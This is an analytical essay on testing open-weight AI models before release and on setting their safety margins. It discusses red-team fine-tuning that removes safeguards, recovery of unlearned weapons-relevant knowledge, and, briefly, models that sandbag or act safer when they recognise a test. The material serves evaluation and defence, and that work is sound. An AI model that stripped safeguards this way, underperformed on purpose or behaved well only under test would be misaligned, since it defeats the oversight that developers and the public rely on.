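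Displacement by newer models offers less protection against misuse. Phones eventually break, but a file of weights can last indefinitely if someone keeps copying it. People intent on misuse may even prefer an old model whose safeguards others have already removed. The old model adds less risk once a newer open-weight model can do the same harm just as easily, but the newer model then poses that danger.

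### Developers can learn from earlier releases

Yudkowsky stresses that engineers build each space probe for a new mission. But space engineers' record has improved where they have been able to repeat earlier work. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on the essay, gives the example of cubesats, very small satellites that teams often build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. That figure later fell to around 20%. The commenter attributes the drop mostly to companies launching many copies of the same design and to teams buying parts that had already flown.

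AI developers have a similar opportunity, since they often release new models that resemble their previous ones. Several researchers made versions of this argument before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and readers of *Irretrievability* quote them in the discussion. Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about controlling AI. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, giving researchers a chance to respond. Joe Carlsmith adds that people can learn from failures that don't wipe out humanity.

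Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that the dispute is about whether people will learn enough before a failure they cannot survive. Another commenter argues by analogy that if you fear a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth as powerful does not show that the full-sized one is safe.

Earlier model releases give a useful warning if a danger grows gradually, for example if each model helps fraudsters slightly more than the last. They give much less warning if a model crosses a threshold, for instance by becoming the first that can carry out a whole cyberattack without an expert.

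Developers also have to find out what went wrong before they can learn from it. A satellite's owner soon knows when it has stopped transmitting, but Casper and colleagues note that the effects of open-weight models are hard to trace, even for researchers who look for them. Several releases without a known disaster could mean that the models were safe, or that nobody connected them with the harm they caused. Even when a developer learns something, it can apply the lesson only to the next model.

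### Can weights be safe on their own?

These differences raise the question of whether safety can be a property of a set of weights. Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in system safety engineering, treats safety as a property of a whole system rather than of its separate parts. For example, a car's brakes and self-driving software may both work as designed, but the car can still crash if the software is programmed with a shorter stopping distance than the brakes can achieve.

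Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, apply this way of thinking to open AI. They imagine an organisation that publishes a formally open language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community, with its code, its training data and a licence that lets anyone change it. If people in the community lack the money or skills to adapt the model, or do not realise that they can, they do not gain the independence that openness was meant to bring. The result can also change over time, for example if a local institution adapts the model but later cannot afford to maintain it.

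Paris and Rismani ask whether openness delivers its benefits, but their reasoning also applies to safety. A system's safety depends partly on enforced limits and on feedback that shows when the system is approaching them. The provider of a hosted model can supply both. Once the weights are public, each user decides which limits to keep, and the developer may get no feedback. The same weights could be safe in a hospital that checks every answer and dangerous on a criminal's computer. They could become more dangerous when someone connects them to new tools, or less dangerous when software makers fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

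The weights still matter, because a model that lacks the knowledge to help make a biological weapon is of little use for that purpose, whoever has it. Every copy keeps this protection until someone adds the missing knowledge, so its value depends on how hard that is to do. Control over how people use a model cannot travel with the weights in the same way, so it has to come from the people and institutions around the model.

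How much one developer's precautions help also depends on what other developers publish. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025 on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. Someone who wanted to misuse such a model could have chosen the one with the weakest safeguards.

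Safety practices for unrepairable machines carry over best to AI models when the developer can complete them before release. Practices that need the owner's cooperation after release can still prevent accidents, but they do little against deliberate misuse.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | What happens with a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-like testing | Yes | Developers should still test a product as people will use it and list how the tests differ from real use. Real use now includes modified copies. |
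| Margin | Yes, but changed | Greater uncertainty still calls for a larger margin. The load now depends on what people try to do, so developers cannot calculate it from physics and it may grow after release. |
| Redundancy | Yes, but changed | One round of fine-tuning can defeat several safeguards in the same weights. A reliable backup has to be outside the weights and beyond the misuser's control. |
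| Safe mode | Not against misuse | Responsible users can build one around the model. A misuser can remove it or leave it out. |
| Update channel | No | The developer can publish a correction, but it reaches only people who choose to install it. |

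## How much can testing before release show?

Testing is one of the engineering practices that carry over best to released models. But a test covers a limited number of cases, and a popular model may answer billions of requests, which limits what a good result can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer picks n requests at random from those that real users will make, and the model handles every one of them safely. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the one for which

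(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes n test trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than about 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, for example, that limit is about one failure in 100 uses.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
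| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A billion uses is a realistic number. Three million copies that each answered one request a day would reach it within a year.

The model may fail far less often than these limits allow, or never, but the developer cannot tell from the test. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If the model is then retrained to remove the fault, strictly speaking the developer has to start counting again, because the retrained model is a new one.

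The acceptable failure rate depends on how harmful a failure would be. One rude answer in 10,000 is a nuisance, but the same rate would be alarming if each failure could help someone start an epidemic.

### Why testing alone cannot support very strong claims

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure to support a claim that an airliner meets this requirement. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit running continuously, or more than three centuries with a thousand.

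The requirement is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

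Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But the bugs that remain are usually the rare ones, which take longest to find. Even if each program had kept improving at the same pace, finding the last bug engineers needed to remove would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

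Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

They also worked out what a period without failures says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

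t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Engineers must observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, and the observer again starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will work next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For an AI developer with ten harmless releases, that would be 11 in 12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next release goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones.

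They accept that engineers can strengthen a claim with other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and simple designs, but they think this does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation. Doubts remain about the test itself, including whether the simulation is accurate and whether the "oracle", the means of deciding if an answer is correct, can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also stressed that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

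AI developers have the same trouble with oracles, the methods used to judge whether a test passed. They can test a model with tens of thousands of requests fairly cheaply, but they often rely on another AI model to grade the answers. If the grader misses some harmful answers, a record of 30,000 trials without a failure may include trials that the model failed.

### Misuse does not happen at random

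The rule of three works only if the test requests are a fair sample of the real ones. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives bad advice can get close to such a sample by testing the model on randomly selected questions from past patients. The result will hold reasonably well as long as the model, the patients and the hospital's procedures stay much the same.

Someone who wants to misuse a model looks for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. A model could refuse 30,000 harmful requests in a row and still comply every time with one particular wording. Once somebody posts that wording online, the average failure rate in the test is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

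Developers cannot check every wording either. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Even after a long search, an untested input could produce worse behaviour than any the testers have found.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, and Butler and Finelli warn that the problem becomes harder if the rate changes. People who download a model change its failure rate on purpose, and Toh and Jain note that no mechanism exists to test the modified copies before people use them.

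Even for an unmodified model, nobody has a complete specification of what it should be able to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose engineers design each part to meet requirements and then check that it does. AI developers train a model first and discover its abilities afterwards. Some of those abilities may appear only when a user phrases a request differently or connects the model to new software.

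### A model may recognise the test

Test questions can look different from ordinary requests, and a capable model might notice this and behave better than it otherwise would. It might also perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more trials would not solve either problem. If a model behaves safely only when it recognises a test, even 30,000 trials without a failure would not show how it will behave in use.

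Some developers now check their models for "evaluation awareness". Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, the American AI company Thinking Machines asked the testing organisation Apollo Research to examine it for this, as well as for scheming and sabotage. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's account, gives no separate result for evaluation awareness. It reports only that the company's outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models.

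Testers can partly check for hidden skills by training a model to perform a task and seeing how well it does, rather than asking it to show the skill and trusting the result. This should make it harder for a model to hide what it can do, though testers still have to know which skills to look for.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

A released model's safeguards may not last, so it helps to know what the model could do without them. In a worst-case modification test, the developer removes the safeguards from its own model, trains it towards a harmful skill as a capable misuser might, and measures how much the modified version can do. The result is the closest thing AI developers have to an upper limit on what a misuser could get the model to do.

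Completing a dangerous task shows that the modified model has the ability. If the model fails, the developer knows only that its own team could not get it to succeed with the methods and money they used.

A developer who doesn't test models with their safeguards removed can get a misleading picture of how danger changes as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI demonstrated this with software that removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

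They measured two things separately. One was how often the model complied with harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The other was how many multiple-choice questions it answered correctly on related technical knowledge. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Dombrowski and colleagues then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

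The "safety gap" is the difference between this score with and without safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%.

Removing the safeguards barely changed what the models knew. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. A model with 85% accuracy would score at most about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) if it complied with 5% of requests, and at most about 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95) if it complied with 95%.

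With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. The larger models contained more knowledge but were also trained well enough to keep refusing. Without safeguards, the score rose steadily with size. A developer who tested only the official versions, which had safeguards, would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest.

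The team also checked whether the modified models were still useful. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for the larger models. A different method, which edits the weights without any training, left the quality of answers about the same. Someone who wants to misuse a model may therefore not have to accept worse answers to make it compliant.

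The score is a rough measure. Answering a multiple-choice question about biology is much easier than making a weapon, and a model that complied with 95% of requests but guessed at random among four answers would still score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones they used in their place. The results are better evidence that refusals hide knowledge than that any of these models could cause a disaster.

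### What prompting misses

Che and colleagues tested how well a developer could get the same information by a simpler method, trying hard to trick the model with prompts. They took an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and applied eight methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, to target biology that could help with weapons. They saved the models at different stages of this training and added one that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65 versions.

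The researchers then tried eleven ways to recover the knowledge. Five used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or its internal activity while it ran. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that some of the versions answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best modification |
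|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting was the most successful method by the researchers' own measure, which scores how well a method removes unwanted knowledge without making the model worse at other things. Testing with prompts alone would have found almost none of that knowledge, since the best prompt attack raised the model's score only from 26% to 28%. But a little further training brought back most of it.

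The original model gained almost nothing from modification, which suggests that the attacks mostly recovered biology the model had already learned. The one method that largely withstood the attacks also damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 model versions. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with a private AISI prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen. It took little effort, at most 16 training steps.

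These results are also useful for hosted models. Nobody can test a model against a trick that hasn't been invented yet, but if fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, a new prompt is less likely to. The study's main weakness is that every version came from the same fairly small model, so the results may not hold for larger or differently trained models.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this approach before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

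The team first decided to imitate a skilled group of attackers with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. They assumed the group could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because a group that could build its own would have little need for OpenAI's.

They then trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained it to do better at biology or at cybersecurity, using the same methods OpenAI uses for its leading models. For biology, this included practice searching the web.

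OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, one of its own hosted models. The company classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 below that level, but had treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High since releasing it in July.

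| Biology task | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory instructions | Worse | Clearly better |

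The results on the long questions show why the modification was necessary. Human experts scored about 20%. The official version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. The modified version scored higher than the experts.

Modification helped less with some skills. Experts scored 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and gpt-oss scored lower even after training on examples made for that purpose. To reduce the chance that models had seen the answers online, OpenAI built a new test from instructions that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not on the internet. It checked the questions against the performance of 12 people with doctorates in biology.

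SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with access to the web.

The cybersecurity results were less worrying. OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the model's improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks that they expected a human professional could break into. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed on all five.

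The gain was small partly because the original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access did not help much because the model did not try to search in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on the skills involved.

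*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public, but would not advance them significantly. Deciding what result is good enough to permit a release is a question about safety margins.

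The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and did not do the same for its rivals. The rivals' worst case may therefore be more dangerous than the tests found, which would mean that gpt-oss adds less risk than it appears to. The comparison also did not show how dangerous the rivals could become, although people could already download them.

### What Thinking Machines reported about Inkling

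Thinking Machines carried out a similar exercise in 2026 for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge, harmful requests and tool use, including a set of prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others examined general misuse and conversations with vulnerable people.

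The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

As described, this was a less demanding test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to stop refusing, but does not describe training them to become better at biology or hacking. It also published no scores and did not name the comparison models, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were. Thinking Machines does consider whether a model makes existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, which test scores tend to miss. A model that is simple to customise, or that accepts photographs and speech, might help someone do harm that they could not have done using an older model with the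 same knowledge.

### What a later attacker might add

A developer has weeks or months to test a model, while attackers have years. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from software that divides a job among several copies of a model. They also did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

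Attackers can also try more often. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but making hundreds on a live system would risk discovery. Attempts may also become cheaper. If the cost of running a model halved every year, after three years 367 attempts would cost as much as 46 do today, and more people could afford to use the same weights in this way.

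Extra effort does not always make a model more capable. OpenAI had several copies of gpt-oss vote on the answers to biology questions, and the scores did not improve. Several other methods each raised cybersecurity scores by no more than four percentage points. An outside group would also have to match OpenAI's training methods and staff, which few can do.

Few researchers seem to have measured later gains directly by returning to old weights after several years and repeating the original tests with newer methods. The best available evidence comes from comparing different methods on the same model. Che and colleagues' results show that the choice of method can make an enormous difference, but not how much attackers will gain from methods not yet invented. Developers have to allow for those gains without a reliable figure.

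Comparisons with other models go out of date more visibly. In August 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's study could get through the study's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. A claim that a model is "no worse than what is already available" therefore covers only the models available at the time of the comparison. AISI used different networks and a different model, so its result does not mean that gpt-oss had hidden skills.

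A developer's motives can also affect the result, since a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to publish it has a reason to stop testing once the scores seem acceptable. Outside testers can help if they are able to do more than chat with the model. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of an open-weight model need full access to its weights and internal workings, because anyone who downloads it will have the same access. They also argue that testers should consider the full range of changes users can make, not just fine-tuning.

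### Matching the tests to the access

The right amount of testing depends on what a release lets people do.

| What the developer offers | What users can do | What the tests should cover |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Send requests | Ordinary use and determined attempts to get round refusals |
| A hosted model with fine-tuning | Also train their own versions under supervision | Modified versions, and whether monitoring catches harmful training |
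| Downloadable weights | Change, combine and run the model unsupervised | Modified versions without filters, trained by a skilled team with a realistic budget |

Many developers have not tested their models in proportion to the access they give. Dombrowski and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for help with weapons but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported a short test of how often Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about topics such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had removed the safeguards before testing. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release with a published modification test, gpt-oss. Inkling now has one too.

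Cost explains some of this. Small developers cannot spend a million dollars imitating an attacker, and doing so would make little sense for a small model that is far weaker than those already available. But many of them can afford the cheaper kind of test. FAR.AI's software is free, and a single powerful server with eight processors is enough to run it on models of up to about 300 billion weights. A developer could start with that software and pay for specialist training only if the first results came close to a dangerous level.

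The developer should also choose its tests to match the widest access it plans to give. Tests suited to a hosted model would have been enough for the twelve days when Kimi K3.1 Pro ran only on Moonshot's servers, but not for the release that followed.

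## How large should the safety margin be?

After measuring the worst that a modified copy of its model can do, a developer has to decide how far that result must be from real danger before it publishes the weights. AI developers have no agreed figure for this margin, whereas an engineer designing a metal bracket for NASA can look up a safety factor of 1.4. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, set out what a margin for open weights should depend on.

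### Four dimensions of risk

Their framework starts from "red lines", meaning outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early signs that a model is approaching a red line. The red lines cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. How close an open-weight model may safely come to a red line depends on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
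|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose supervision | Anyone can use it for anything, in any country |
| Threat source | Who or what might cause harm, including accidents | Every kind of misuser gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without its safeguards | The relevant ability is what a skilled, well-funded team could get out of the weights |
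| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can adapt the model too, but they have to move faster than attackers |

Environment, threat and capability determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four together instead of setting a separate threshold for each. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable later, once defences have improved.

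One argument is that an open-weight model crosses a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test. The hosted model's filters and account checks keep people who would misuse it from using some of its ability, but the open-weight model has no such protection. The open-weight model is therefore riskier at the same score and needs a lower limit.

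The argument assumes that the hosted model's safeguards work. Tse and colleagues concede that they sometimes don't, for example when a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model and they train away its refusals. But weak safeguards on hosted models are a reason to lower the limit for hosted models, not to raise the limit for open weights.

The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with fully open weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

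Open-weight models differ most from hosted models in the yellow zone. A developer can often release a hosted model in that zone with closer monitoring and stricter filters, but those precautions are lost when the weights are public. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework can only leave the problem to hosting sites, defenders and everyone else around the model.

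Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the limit for open weights should be, so two developers could read the framework carefully and still put the same model in different zones.

### Halfway to an expert

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to giving a number. It notes that Anthropic defined its red line for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of human expertise. For models that a developer intends to publish, it suggests setting the threshold well below that line, perhaps halfway to expert level. It also suggests ignoring safeguards when setting some of these thresholds, because users can get round nearly all safeguards.

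The halfway rule is simple, but its result depends heavily on which test is used. It would have stopped the release of gpt-oss because the modified model outscored the experts on OpenAI's long questions about biological threats. But the experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

Even "halfway" is ambiguous. If experts score 75% on a multiple-choice test and guessing earns 25%, the halfway point could be 37.5% or 50%.

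Raman and colleagues are more precise about measurement error. A developer can compare the threshold with its best estimate of how much a model helps, or with the top of the range in which the true figure probably lies. For example, a trial might measure how often novices succeed at a dangerous task with and without a model, where a rise of 20 percentage points would be intolerable. If the trial finds a rise of 12 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 22, the model passes on the best estimate but fails on the top of the range.

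In that case, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the range. If the estimate stayed at 12, the new range would be 7 to 17, and the model would pass. A developer can therefore reduce the margin for measurement error by testing more, but more testing does not reduce the margin needed for methods that nobody has invented yet.

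### A worked example

Suppose harm becomes unacceptable at 100 on an invented scale of dangerous capability. The developer starts at 100 and subtracts an allowance for each thing that could make the model more dangerous than its test score suggests.

| | Open-weight model | Hosted model that the provider can withdraw within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which harm becomes unacceptable | 100 | 100 |
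| What modification may add | −15 | −5 |
| Later gains from better tools and methods | −20 (over two years) | −1 (over one month) |
| Measurement error | −10 | −10 |
| Highest acceptable score | 55 | 84 |

An open-weight model must measure 55 or less, while a hosted one can measure up to 84. These limits correspond to factors of safety of about 1.8 (100 ÷ 55) for the open-weight model and about 1.2 (100 ÷ 84) for the hosted one.

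The two limits are 29 points apart, and 19 of those points come from time, so with these numbers the inability to withdraw the model matters more than the ease of modifying it. Making the open-weight model as hard to modify as the hosted one would raise its limit only from 55 to 65.

A developer that has already run a worst-case modification test should not subtract the full 15 points again. It can compare the modified copy's score with a limit of 70, perhaps lowered by a few points in case an attacker does better than its own team.

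The two-year period is also a choice. Weights can last indefinitely, and if later gains continued at the same rate, four years of them would total 40 points and lower the limit to 35. A developer that kept extending the period would never publish anything. The period could sensibly end when society is expected to have adequate defences, or when other public models are expected to be able to do the same harm.

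### Why real margins are harder to calculate

No single scale measures dangerous capability, partly because it involves many different skills. Tse and colleagues point to "bottleneck" capabilities, which determine whether a particular harm is possible at all. A model could know a lot of biology but lack the one practical skill that a novice needs, so its average score would overstate the danger. Another model with a lower average might have that skill.

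Capability is also only a stand-in for risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Raman and colleagues explain that companies mostly set thresholds by capability because estimates of rare disasters are so uncertain. Much therefore depends on the judgment of whoever decides where 100 is. That level can also change. If better-protected computer networks raised it to 110, the limit for an open-weight model would rise from 55 to 65 without any change in the model.

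The allowances may not simply add up either. Some overlap, since a better fine-tuning method discovered next year would count both as modification and as a later gain. If the three allowances were percentage increases that compound, the limit would be 100 ÷ (1.15 × 1.20 × 1.10), or about 66. If they were independent uncertainties, they would be unlikely to all reach their highest values together, so a statistician might combine them as √(15² + 20² + 10²), or about 27, and set the limit at 73.

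Fine-tuning and better tools could also do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects suggests. Consider an attack with 32 steps, the same number as in AISI's main simulated network, and assume the model gets one independent try at each step. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If fine-tuning raised its success rate per step to 95%, it would complete the attack 19% of the time, and if better tools then raised the rate to 99%, it would do so 72% of the time. A model that seems far from dangerous may therefore need only two modest improvements to become dangerous.

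Simple subtraction is a reasonable starting point because it is fairly cautious and anyone can check it. But AI developers have no long record of similar cases, like the one behind NASA's factor of 1.4, to show whether the result is adequate.

### More dangerous than what?

The worked example uses a fixed level of unacceptable harm. Many developers instead consider their model's marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim about the dangers of open weights is incomplete without this comparison.

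One proposed method for assessing the risk that open-weight models add has six steps. The assessor names the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and lists the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states any assumptions. A model that describes a dangerous germ adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

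Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open-weight models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws. But they found considerable added risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop.

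Their cybersecurity judgement depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools, and on AI not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look much weaker after GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

An assessment of marginal risk also needs a baseline, and the choice can decide the answer.

| Baseline | What the comparison is good for | What it misses |
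|---|---|---|
| Internet searches and older tools | Finding out whether AI adds anything | Open-weight models that people already have |
| Hosted models | Finding out whether the ability is new | Providers can monitor or withdraw hosted models |
| Existing open-weight models | Finding out whether holding this one back would prevent anything | The baseline rises with each release |
| A fixed level of harm | Deciding when the total risk is too high | Someone else may already have passed that level |

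Raman and colleagues object particularly to treating open-weight and hosted models as equally permanent when comparing them. If the provider withdrew the hosted model, the ability it provided would become scarcer again, unless another developer had meanwhile published an equally capable model.

### How each release can excuse the next

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model available scores 50 on the invented scale, and developers agree that a new one may score up to 5 points more than the best already published. If each release uses the full allowance, the first scores 55, the second 60, and the tenth 100, where harm becomes unacceptable,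 even though every developer has followed the rule. A fixed limit of 55 would have allowed only the first of the ten.

The ten releases could come from several companies, each of which could point to a rival's model and not feel responsible for the total.

OpenAI justified its 2025 release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard a "moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In 2026 Thinking Machines also compared its Inkling model with existing open-weight models, which had improved by then. If any of these releases had been unsafe, comparing it with the others might not have revealed the problem, though this does not prove that any of them was.

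Tse and colleagues recognise that risks can accumulate and advise developers to review the trend periodically. But part of their framework compares open-weight models with the best hosted models, which keep improving. They recommend the most intensive checks for an open-weight model that surpasses the best hosted models, standard checks for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. A model that needed intensive checks one year could therefore qualify for lighter measures the next, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

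Defenders of marginal risk reply that withholding a model prevents nothing if it can do no more harm than one that is already free to download. A criminal will use the available model, and people lose whatever the withheld one does better. This seems right when the withheld model really can do no more harm.

However, equivalence is harder to establish than it sounds, because two models with the same score may differ in how cheap or easy they are to misuse. The reply also covers only models that add nothing, so it does not support a rule that lets every release add a little.

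A developer can use marginal risk to judge whether holding a model back would do any good, and a fixed limit to decide when small additions of risk have to stop. To keep the baseline from rising with each release, the developer can compare each new model both with last month's releases and with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

A fixed limit works only if other developers keep to it, because once one of them publishes a model above the limit, everyone else's restraint achieves much less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds no commonly adopted standard for release decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

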